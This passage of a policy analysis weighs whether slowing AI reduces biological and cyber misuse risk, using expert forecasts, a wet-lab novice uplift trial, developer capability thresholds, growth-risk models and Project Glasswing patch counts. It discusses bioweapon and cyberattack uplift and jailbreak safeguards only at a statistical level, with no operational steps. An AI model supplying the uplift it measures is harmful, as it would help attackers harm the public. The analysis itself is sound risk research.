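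Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. But the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken at face value, this means the yearly risk is now about 1.5%, and most of that risk comes from uplift that existing AI already provides, which a delay would not remove.

After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that the experts in the first survey may have read too much into the test. Someone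 who expects a capability after 2030 but is asked to imagine it arriving in early 2026 will probably imagine much faster AI progress in general. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then include the effects of many other capabilities.

The forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. "Human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so part of the 0.3% isn't misuse.

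The first group of experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, safeguards prevent about 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds, without delaying AI. But the scenario also required developers to keep frontier models proprietary, so the lower forecast doesn't cover the case where open-weight models offer the same help.

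### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits the risk into steps, which makes it easier to see what most affects the estimate. His model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It leaves out attacks by states and attacks with agents such as anthrax.

The model starts with the number of people who have enough education and money to make an attempt. It multiplies this by the share who could synthesise a known virus in a laboratory, and then by the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where someone might stop them. It then multiplies by the chance that such a person tries in a given year. The last factor is the share of releases that "take off", meaning they kill at least 10,000 people, which is about 20%.

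Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a scenario where AI passes two tests. It raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise influenza in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and it helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Arrows in the table show how his inputs change in that scenario.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Real-world success | Attempts per million capable people per year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
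|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |
| All | | | | | 0.17% → 1.4% |

The last column comes from multiplying his central values. His own totals are 0.15% and 1.05%, which come from simulations that let the inputs vary. (His summary table labels the real-world figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. But he defines the input as a success rate, and reading it that way gives totals closer to his.)

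PhDs account for about 70% of the risk today. In the AI scenario, science and engineering graduates account for more than 60%, because there are over a hundred times as many of them as PhDs. If AI changed only laboratory success, the total risk would rise to about 0.8%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that people without a PhD become twice as likely to attempt an attack. Righetti rates the evidence on both laboratory success and willingness to attack as low, and a laboratory trial can improve only the evidence on success.

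Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for today's risk and 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. His estimates roughly agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but he used that survey as one of his sources, so the agreement adds less support than an independent match would.

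### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory step with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

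The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The median prediction in Parry and colleagues' survey was higher, at 27% with AI and 12% without, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

Too few people succeeded for the comparison to provide much evidence about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of just over ten percentage points. Righetti's scenario involves a gain of that size, although his test is harder because people must complete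 the whole process for influenza.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The estimated uplift was 1.42 times on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times on the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Other results also suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

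People gained far more from AI when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

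Laboratory work probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since it depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But novices may also have used AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. As people get better at using AI, they may gain more even from models that already exist. A delay would not prevent that increase, which nobody could have measured when the delay began.

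Neither study measured what the models of 2026 can do. The laboratory participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious, and the forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI. Parry and colleagues also point out that AI's scores on biology tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

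### From success on a task to attacks per year

To include a gain in laboratory skill in a delay model, we have to convert it into a yearly probability. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this for several hypothetical results of a future trial. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak was 0.3% a year if 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of success therefore adds about 0.02 percentage points to the forecast yearly risk.

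The estimated uplift of 1.32 times would raise success on the core tasks from 6.6% to 8.7%, which adds about 0.04 points a year. The ends of the interval give a range from a reduction of 0.04 points to an increase of 0.18. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the real results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

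Righetti's scenario implies a much steeper conversion, in which a 10-point increase in laboratory success accompanies a 0.9-point increase in yearly risk. Some of the gap arises because his scenario also includes better planning and more attempts. The two conversions also use different laboratory tests.

In his model, if AI raised laboratory success 1.42 times for everyone without a PhD and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.17%, or to 0.22% at the top of the interval. Doubling the success of PhDs alone, as in his AI scenario, would raise it to about 0.25%. The trial tested people without PhDs, whose help from AI matters less at today's skill levels. An analyst who concludes from it that uplift is negligible is assuming that trained biologists also gain little.

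### Trained biologists and newer models

The trial directly addressed only the danger from novices, as Righetti, a senior author of the trial, acknowledged in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Studies of expert teams working on new weapons are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and the research needs closer oversight.

System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, include some evidence about experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

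In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious errors. Anthropic still thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

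The trials behind this judgement were small, and the teams produced only plans, rather than organisms. In one trial, three experts in plant disease and three generalist biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI to design a defence against a crop disease. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days without AI. Two of the generalist teams beat all three expert teams. If AI had made the teams equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with AI cancelling out the experts' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish this, and no team worked without AI for comparison. In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift from AI at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

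Anthropic also classified Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in September, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for new weapons, so "not CB-2" may not mean the same thing in every card.

Righetti quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. He calculates that his AI scenario would cause around $100 billion of expected damage a year, enough to meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

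Developers use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, not to estimate the probability of an attack. An analyst who enters Righetti's 1% a year because a model has CB-1 capabilities is assuming that AI already enables an extra tenth of science graduates to synthesise influenza, which Anthropic hasn't claimed. Righetti's 1% is also conditional on no further safeguards, but Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous requests and judges the remaining CB-1 risk low but not negligible.

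Some trained scientists look for this kind of help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a case from May 2026 in which a scientist used Claude on a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. It also said it couldn't always distinguish weapons research from legitimate medical research, so its count of blocked cases isn't a count of attempts to build weapons. Righetti's estimates cover only individuals and very small groups, so any risk from work for a military body would be additional.

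### Cyberattacks

Most of the evidence on cyberattacks is about what models can do rather than uplift. In the September card, Claude Opus 5.5 matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on all of Anthropic's reported cyber evaluations, though Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop new offensive capabilities. In separate tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Establishing uplift from these results would also require knowing how well attackers do with the tools they already have.

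Anthropic has also documented real misuse. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) describes an Anthropic report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's seven categories include cyber operations, and the people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic believed that in one group of cases government actors in China and Iran were using its models to watch dissidents, among other purposes. The cases are good evidence that capable organisations want AI's help, but poor evidence of how much more harm they did with it, since many could have used other tools and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable.

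To kill large numbers of people, an attacker who had broken into a system would also have to disable something that lives depend on, such as power or hospitals, and keep it disabled for longer than people could cope. Neither the forecasting surveys nor Righetti's model covers this, so an analyst can't borrow their yearly figures for cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, which makes the net effect even harder to estimate.

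Even a large increase in the chance of catastrophe might hardly change a delay model directly. If AI added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. That would shorten the 9.4-year delay in Bostrom's simple model by about 20 minutes. The added risk wouldn't change Binder's model at all unless the attack could permanently ruin humanity's future.

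Cyber uplift may matter more because it could also increase biological uplift. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. The developer could not withdraw a stolen copy.

### From 100,000 deaths to extinction

Binder's model counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, so an analyst can't enter a 0.3% or 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people as d. Such an epidemic would kill about one person in 80,000. Righetti's model doesn't estimate the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe either. His 90% range for deaths in an outbreak that takes off is 100,000 to 10 million, and 10 million is only about 0.1% of the world's population.

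For a rough conversion, estimates of existential risk from pathogens can be expressed as annual rates and compared with the 0.3% forecast. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics is about 0.033% a year, or 11% of the forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%. Over 78 years, that is about 0.013% a year, or 4% of the forecast. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.012% by 2100 is about 0.00015% a year, or 0.05% of the forecast.

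These comparisons are across different people and slightly different outcomes, but the conversion rates differ by a factor of more than 200, which is too much for definitions alone to explain.

The table applies each rate to Binder's model with the earlier inputs: a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a background hazard of 0.1%. Without misuse, the best wait is 30 years. The third column uses the experts' estimate of an increase of 1.2 points a year, and the last uses the 0.04 points that the laboratory trial suggests.

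| Source of the existential risk estimate | Share of major epidemics that end in existential catastrophe | Wait shortened by, if AI adds 1.2 points | Wait shortened by, if AI adds 0.04 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 11% | 8 years | 5 months |
| Tournament specialists | 4% | 4 years | 2 months |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.05% | 3 weeks | less than a day |

An analyst could therefore accept the highest estimate of uplift and still find that it makes no practical difference to the length of the wait. Better trials of novices would narrow the gap between the last two columns but not between the rows.

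The table also assumes that AI raises the chance of extinction in the same proportion as the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, but this may be wrong. A novice who follows AI's instructions for making a known virus adds to the number of epidemics, though known viruses have not come close to killing everyone. A system that helped experts design a new pathogen could raise the risk of extinction by a larger proportion than the number of outbreaks. In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI also helps discover new viruses. CB-2 capabilities are therefore probably more important than CB-1 capabilities for Binder's model, although the best trial measured something closer to CB-1.

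Bostrom's model instead uses expected deaths. Righetti's scenario adds about 12,000 a year, which would shorten the 9.4-year delay by around four hours. But his range of deaths largely excludes the worst outcomes, which can dominate the average. If 0.05% of the added epidemics killed everyone, they would add about 37,000 expected deaths a year, three times his whole estimate. At Ord's rate of 11%, they would add about eight million, enough to shorten the delay by nearly four months. Rare outbreaks that kill everyone therefore matter more than typical ones that kill two or three million in a person-affecting model too.

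### How much uplift the baseline already contains

The 0.3% in the first survey was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so each expert had to allow for whatever AI might be able to do by then. It is therefore not an estimate of the risk without AI, though it is easy to mistake for one.

Suppose an expert thought there was a 10% chance that AI would match the best virologists by early 2026, and put the yearly risk at 1.5% if it did. If the expert's overall forecast was 0.3%, the risk without that capability would be about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is about 0.3%. Nearly half of this expert's "baseline" would then be the expected effect of AI. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% would slightly understate the effect of the capability. An analyst who used 0.3% as the yearly risk without AI, then added an uplift estimate from another source, would count part of the uplift twice.

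The same caution applies to Righetti's 0.15% baseline, because it describes the period before AI crosses his two thresholds rather than a world without AI. Historical records have the opposite problem, because attacks before 2022 involved almost no help from language models.

The laboratory trial had the cleanest comparison because the researchers blocked AI for the internet group, but four of the 76 people in it still reported using AI tools occasionally. As more people use AI to learn and work, a group without AI will become harder to arrange and less representative of the real world.

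That group isn't the most useful comparison for a decision about delay, because people who want to misuse AI during a delay will have the models already in circulation. A trial that gave one group those models and another the newest ones would measure further uplift directly.

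## Whether a slower pace shortens or lengthens exposure before protection arrives

Slowing AI can make each of the next few years safer and still increase the total danger from misuse. Attackers get new help more slowly, but if only more advanced AI can stop them, protection also arrives later. The net effect depends on whether the danger in a given year comes from how advanced AI is, how fast it is changing, or how far defences have fallen behind.

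### When danger depends on the level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the yearly chance of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. A given level of technology can include dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, as well as protections, such as better vaccines. If δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A, the total over all time is:

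X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. The first integral adds up the hazard year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. If progress is twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level and faces half the risk there. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X).

If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any steady pace. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite, faster progress lowers the total risk because the safe period arrives sooner. Acceleration may make the next few years more dangerous, but in this model it can't raise the total risk. Stopping forever is the worst choice, for the same reason as in Binder's model.

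The gain from going faster can be modest. In a simulation that also includes safety policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, which gives a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Their result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

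### A five-year exposure window

Suppose AI starts to help attackers today, and a system that can protect people arrives in five years. If the annual misuse hazard rises evenly from zero to 0.4% over those five years, it averages 0.2%, and the total risk is about 1.0%. If AI develops at half the speed, the same rise takes ten years. The average hazard is still 0.2% a year, so the total risk is about 2.0%.

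| Period | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Years 6 to 10 | none | 1.5% |
| Total | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The slowdown halves the hazard throughout the first five years. Even in year seven, people on the slow path have faced slightly less total danger than they would have on the fast one. All the extra danger comes at the end, when attackers have strong AI and nobody yet has protection. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* concedes, by the same arithmetic, that a short window means less biological risk.

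A pause has a different effect depending on when it starts. The next table shows several ways of postponing protection by two years.

| Form of the two-year delay | Total misuse hazard |
|---|---|
| No delay | 1.0% |
| Pause before AI starts to help attackers | 1.0% |
| Slowdown during the first half of the window | 1.2% |
| Slowdown throughout the window | 1.4% |
| Pause at the midpoint | 1.4% |
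| Pause just before protection arrives | 1.8% |

A pause before the window opens adds no misuse hazard. A pause at the window's midpoint adds 0.2 points a year, and one just before protection arrives adds 0.4.

These figures assume that developers never make up the lost time. If they gather chips and ideas during a pause and then catch up with their original path, protection arrives on schedule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a temporary change in the level of technology lowers total risk whenever the temporary level is safer. In the example, holding AI at the midpoint for a year and then catching up at once would lower total risk by about 0.04 points.

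A slowdown that increases misuse risk may still be worthwhile. Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and safety research reduces it at a rate of 10% a year. Launching in ten years instead of five lowers it from 6.1% to 3.7%, a gain of 2.4 points. The slowdown adds one point of misuse risk and, if other background hazards are 0.1% a year, half a point of other risk. The total added risk is 1.5 points, so the slowdown is worthwhile. But if the transition risk starts at 5%, the gain is only 1.2 points and the slowdown does more harm than good.

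### When danger comes from each advance

Some dangers come from the arrival of new models. Suppose ten new models will appear before protection arrives, and each briefly adds danger, totaling 0.1 percentage points of risk, until people learn to contain it. The ten models together add 1 percentage point of risk, whether they appear over five years or ten.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger of this kind transition risk, a term that covers the risk from any technological development, not only from launching advanced AI. In their model, the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Halving the speed therefore multiplies the total hazard by 2^(1−ζ). If ζ is 1, as with the ten bursts, pace makes no difference. If ζ is above 1, slower is safer, perhaps because several new dangers at once overwhelm the people responding. If ζ is below 1, faster is safer,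 perhaps because one response can deal with several dangers at once.

An argument for never building a technology doesn't automatically support building it slowly. If all the danger comes from change, a permanent halt is the safest path because nobody ever reaches the more dangerous technologies, whereas a slower path still reaches all of them.

A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* criticised an earlier version of the model. The commenter expected the hazard to fall almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies, but thought a sudden leap to the end of growth would surely carry a lot of risk. This objection applies well to dangers that surprise people, but less well to instructions that attackers already have. Those instructions keep working even if nobody publishes new ones, and they become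 less dangerous only as people build defences against them.

### When defence lags behind attack

Suppose defenders always need one year to learn how to stop each new kind of attack that AI makes possible. The gap between attack and defence is then the amount of progress AI makes in a year, so halving the pace of progress halves the gap.

If the hazard is proportional to the gap, half speed also halves the yearly hazard, but the window lasts twice as long, so the total hazard doesn't change. If the hazard rises with the square of the gap, half speed cuts the yearly hazard to a quarter and the total falls by half. That could happen if slightly outdated defences stop most attacks but badly outdated ones stop hardly any.

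The arithmetic is the same as for ζ, so one table covers both. The table starts from the full-speed case, a hazard of 0.2% a year for five years, or 1.0% in total.

| How the yearly hazard depends on the speed of progress or the gap | Yearly hazard at half speed | Total at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| With the square root | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| In proportion | 0.1% | 1.0% |
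| With the square | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A pause also looks better in this model than in the earlier one. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, it falls from 0.2% to zero over the first year of a pause, as defenders catch up. That year adds 0.1 points of risk. After the pause, the gap takes a year to reopen, which reduces risk by 0.1 points, so even a long pause in the middle of the window adds no net risk. This assumes that attackers learn nothing new from existing models during the pause, which is doubtful.

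The lag is probably roughly fixed in years if defenders are waiting for clinical trials or new laws. But if they are waiting for the next generation of AI to find a countermeasure, slower progress lengthens the lag. At half speed, the gap then stays as wide as before and lasts twice as long, which returns the total to 2.0%.

### When defences improve with time

In the original five-year example, the hazard depends only on what AI can do. Developing AI at half speed doubles the time spent at each level of capability, so the total risk stays the same only if the extra time for adaptation halves the hazard at every level.

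How fast would defences have to improve to achieve something like this? Suppose they reduce the hazard at a steady rate from the start of the window, regardless of how quickly AI develops.

| Rate at which defences reduce the hazard | Total at full speed | Total at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 10% a year | 0.72% | 1.06% |
| 25% a year | 0.45% | 0.46% |
| 40% a year | 0.30% | 0.23% |

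The two speeds are about equally dangerous when defences improve at 25% a year, meaning each year removes about 22% of the remaining hazard. A five-year pause before the window opens would be much safer than a slowdown that adds five years to it. If defences improve at 10% a year, total risk would be 0.44% with the pause and 1.06% with the slowdown. But that pause is no longer possible if existing models already give attackers dangerous help.

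Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of defences that improve with calendar time. They set the hazard equal to the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time and the second factor represents safety policies and tools that improve independently of the pace of technology. If technology grows like (1 + t)^k with k below 1, long-run survival is possible. If an acceleration raises k above 1, safety improves too slowly to offset the growth in technology, and catastrophe becomes certain.

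They get the opposite result when policy responds well to progress. As in Jones's model, people value safety more as they grow richer, so they give up more consumption for it. The hazard rises and then falls, as pollution does in some accounts of economic development. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a more valuable future justifies stricter policy even before the growth arrives. In their model, this policy response makes long-run survival possible only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it does under the logarithmic utility that Jones used.

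Good policy can also make faster progress safer when ζ is somewhat above 1, at least once people have started paying for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their equations overstate one reason for this. In the equations, a safety measure protects against any number of simultaneous dangers at no extra cost. Testing wastewater for pathogens works that way, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

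In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list what someone has to believe before the result favours faster AI:

- AI speeds up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers make good trade-offs between consumption and safety.

They cite work by Shulman and Thornley that disputes the last of these. They add that the result has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate AI use or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

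In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats this as a general argument against slowing down. But it also quotes their explanation that the safest rate can be finite, because faster growth may increase transition risk. A finite, positive rate could be higher or lower than today's, so the result rules out a permanent halt without showing that a slowdown would be a mistake.

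### How quickly defenders fix software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project tests the earlier claim that a short head start is enough.

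According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Some of them also fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Business customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to companies working on their own code.

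Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, were much slower to patch flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the flaws nobody had patched yet.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, once in September and again in November. The table compares his counts with Anthropic's. His totals for reported flaws include both the entries marked as fixed and those still awaiting a fix.

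| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only | Anthropic | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 8 September | Garrity | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| 9 November | Garrity | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The November counts match on how many flaws Anthropic had reported but differ on how many of those flaws maintainers had fixed. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, which might explain part of the difference. Anthropic made more than half of its reports after early September, so many maintainers were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before a flaw becomes public.

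Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which gives a much lower figure of under 1%. This is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing because the findings are "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Many won't be real. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

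Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month over the first seven months. At that rate, the nearly 4,500 reported flaws that remained in November would take about four years to fix. The rate may well rise as maintainers work through the recent reports, but discovery has far outpaced repair. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws because it didn't have enough people to check the rest.

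A patch also protects only those who install it. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that attackers can use a new patch to learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Anyone slow to install it could then be in more danger than before its release.

The danger may be smaller than the backlog suggests. Garrity said attackers were exploiting almost none of the published flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check its data. If other models are just as good, attackers may already have had similar help, which would make the head start smaller than it seemed.

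A short head start seems enough for an organisation like Mozilla, which controls its code and has staff to repair it, but not for much open-source software. According to TechTarget, Anthropic was already planning in late May to release Mythos within weeks, which implies a head start of a few months. For open-source software, the lag depends mostly on people, so slower releases would give maintainers more time for each new wave of flaws. Hiring more maintainers would also help, without slowing releases. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a shift in this direction, from finding flaws towards getting patches written and installed.

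### How quickly biological defences can arrive

Vaccines depend even more on calendar time. Researchers designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines about eleven months later, after large trials, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Better AI could easily speed up design, but saving months would require faster trials and manufacturing, or factories that governments had prepared in advance.

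Software can quickly compare orders for synthetic DNA with known dangerous sequences, so screening needs no scientific breakthrough. The delay comes mostly from getting every seller to screen, and an attacker needs only one who doesn't. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA need similar controls.

Air filtration works even against pathogens that nobody has seen before, but installing it is slow. Ventilation equipment often lasts 15 years or more, so adding better filters only when owners replace old systems would take far longer than a five-year window. Governments could speed this up by paying for portable filters or early upgrades.

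None of these defences will get built just because more time passes. One commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argued that COVID-19 should have led to major investment in air filtration and in monitoring sewage for new pathogens, but mostly hadn't. If a slowdown led to equally little progress, the 10% row of the earlier table would be too optimistic, and the row with no improvement would be closer to the truth.

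### Protection from weaker AI

The software evidence shows that AI well short of superintelligence can provide protection, and screening and filtration hardly need AI at all. The 2.0% total for half speed, however, depends on the assumption that protection has to wait for the most advanced AI. If separate work on defences ends the period of exposure in year five regardless of how fast frontier AI advances, the same slowdown reduces the total from 1.0% to 0.5%.

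At half speed, the total doesn't reach 1.0% until just after year seven. In this example, a slowdown can therefore delay protection by up to two years and still reduce the danger from misuse.

The protection that weaker systems provide may not last, however. A filter installed today would probably still catch a pathogen that a later AI helped to design, but a vaccine might not. Repairs made with a Mythos-level model might likewise leave flaws that only a stronger model could find. If frontier AI keeps improving, defenders have to keep up, so partial protection lowers the hazard but may not end it.

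These examples favour building defensive AI first, which changes the order of progress more than its speed. In the earlier table, if defences improve by 25% a year instead of 10%, the total risk falls from 0.72% to 0.45% at full speed and from 1.06% to 0.46% at half speed. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down could therefore both support building defences first, and they would have less to disagree about, since at 25% the two speeds are almost equally dangerous.

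The commenter who wanted better air filtration also complained that people who cite biological risk as a reason to stop AI almost never say which countermeasures they need time to develop. If they specified, for example, that a pause would give governments three years to screen DNA orders and install filters in hospitals, an analyst could estimate how much hazard those measures would remove and compare it with the hazard people would face while waiting.

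## Whether misuse capability keeps spreading when the frontier slows

Anyone who pauses AI to gain time for better defences also needs to know what attackers will have during that time. Holding the most advanced models at one level doesn't hold attackers at one level, because help can reach them through five channels:

- better models from the leading developers
- open-weight models that catch up with the leaders
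- cheaper training and running of models with a given capability
- specialised biological design tools
- growing skill in using the systems that already exist

A frontier pause directly affects only the first. Its effect on the other four determines how much uplift remains in the background hazard during the wait.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The open models were four months behind on average. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always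 release their best models.

Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

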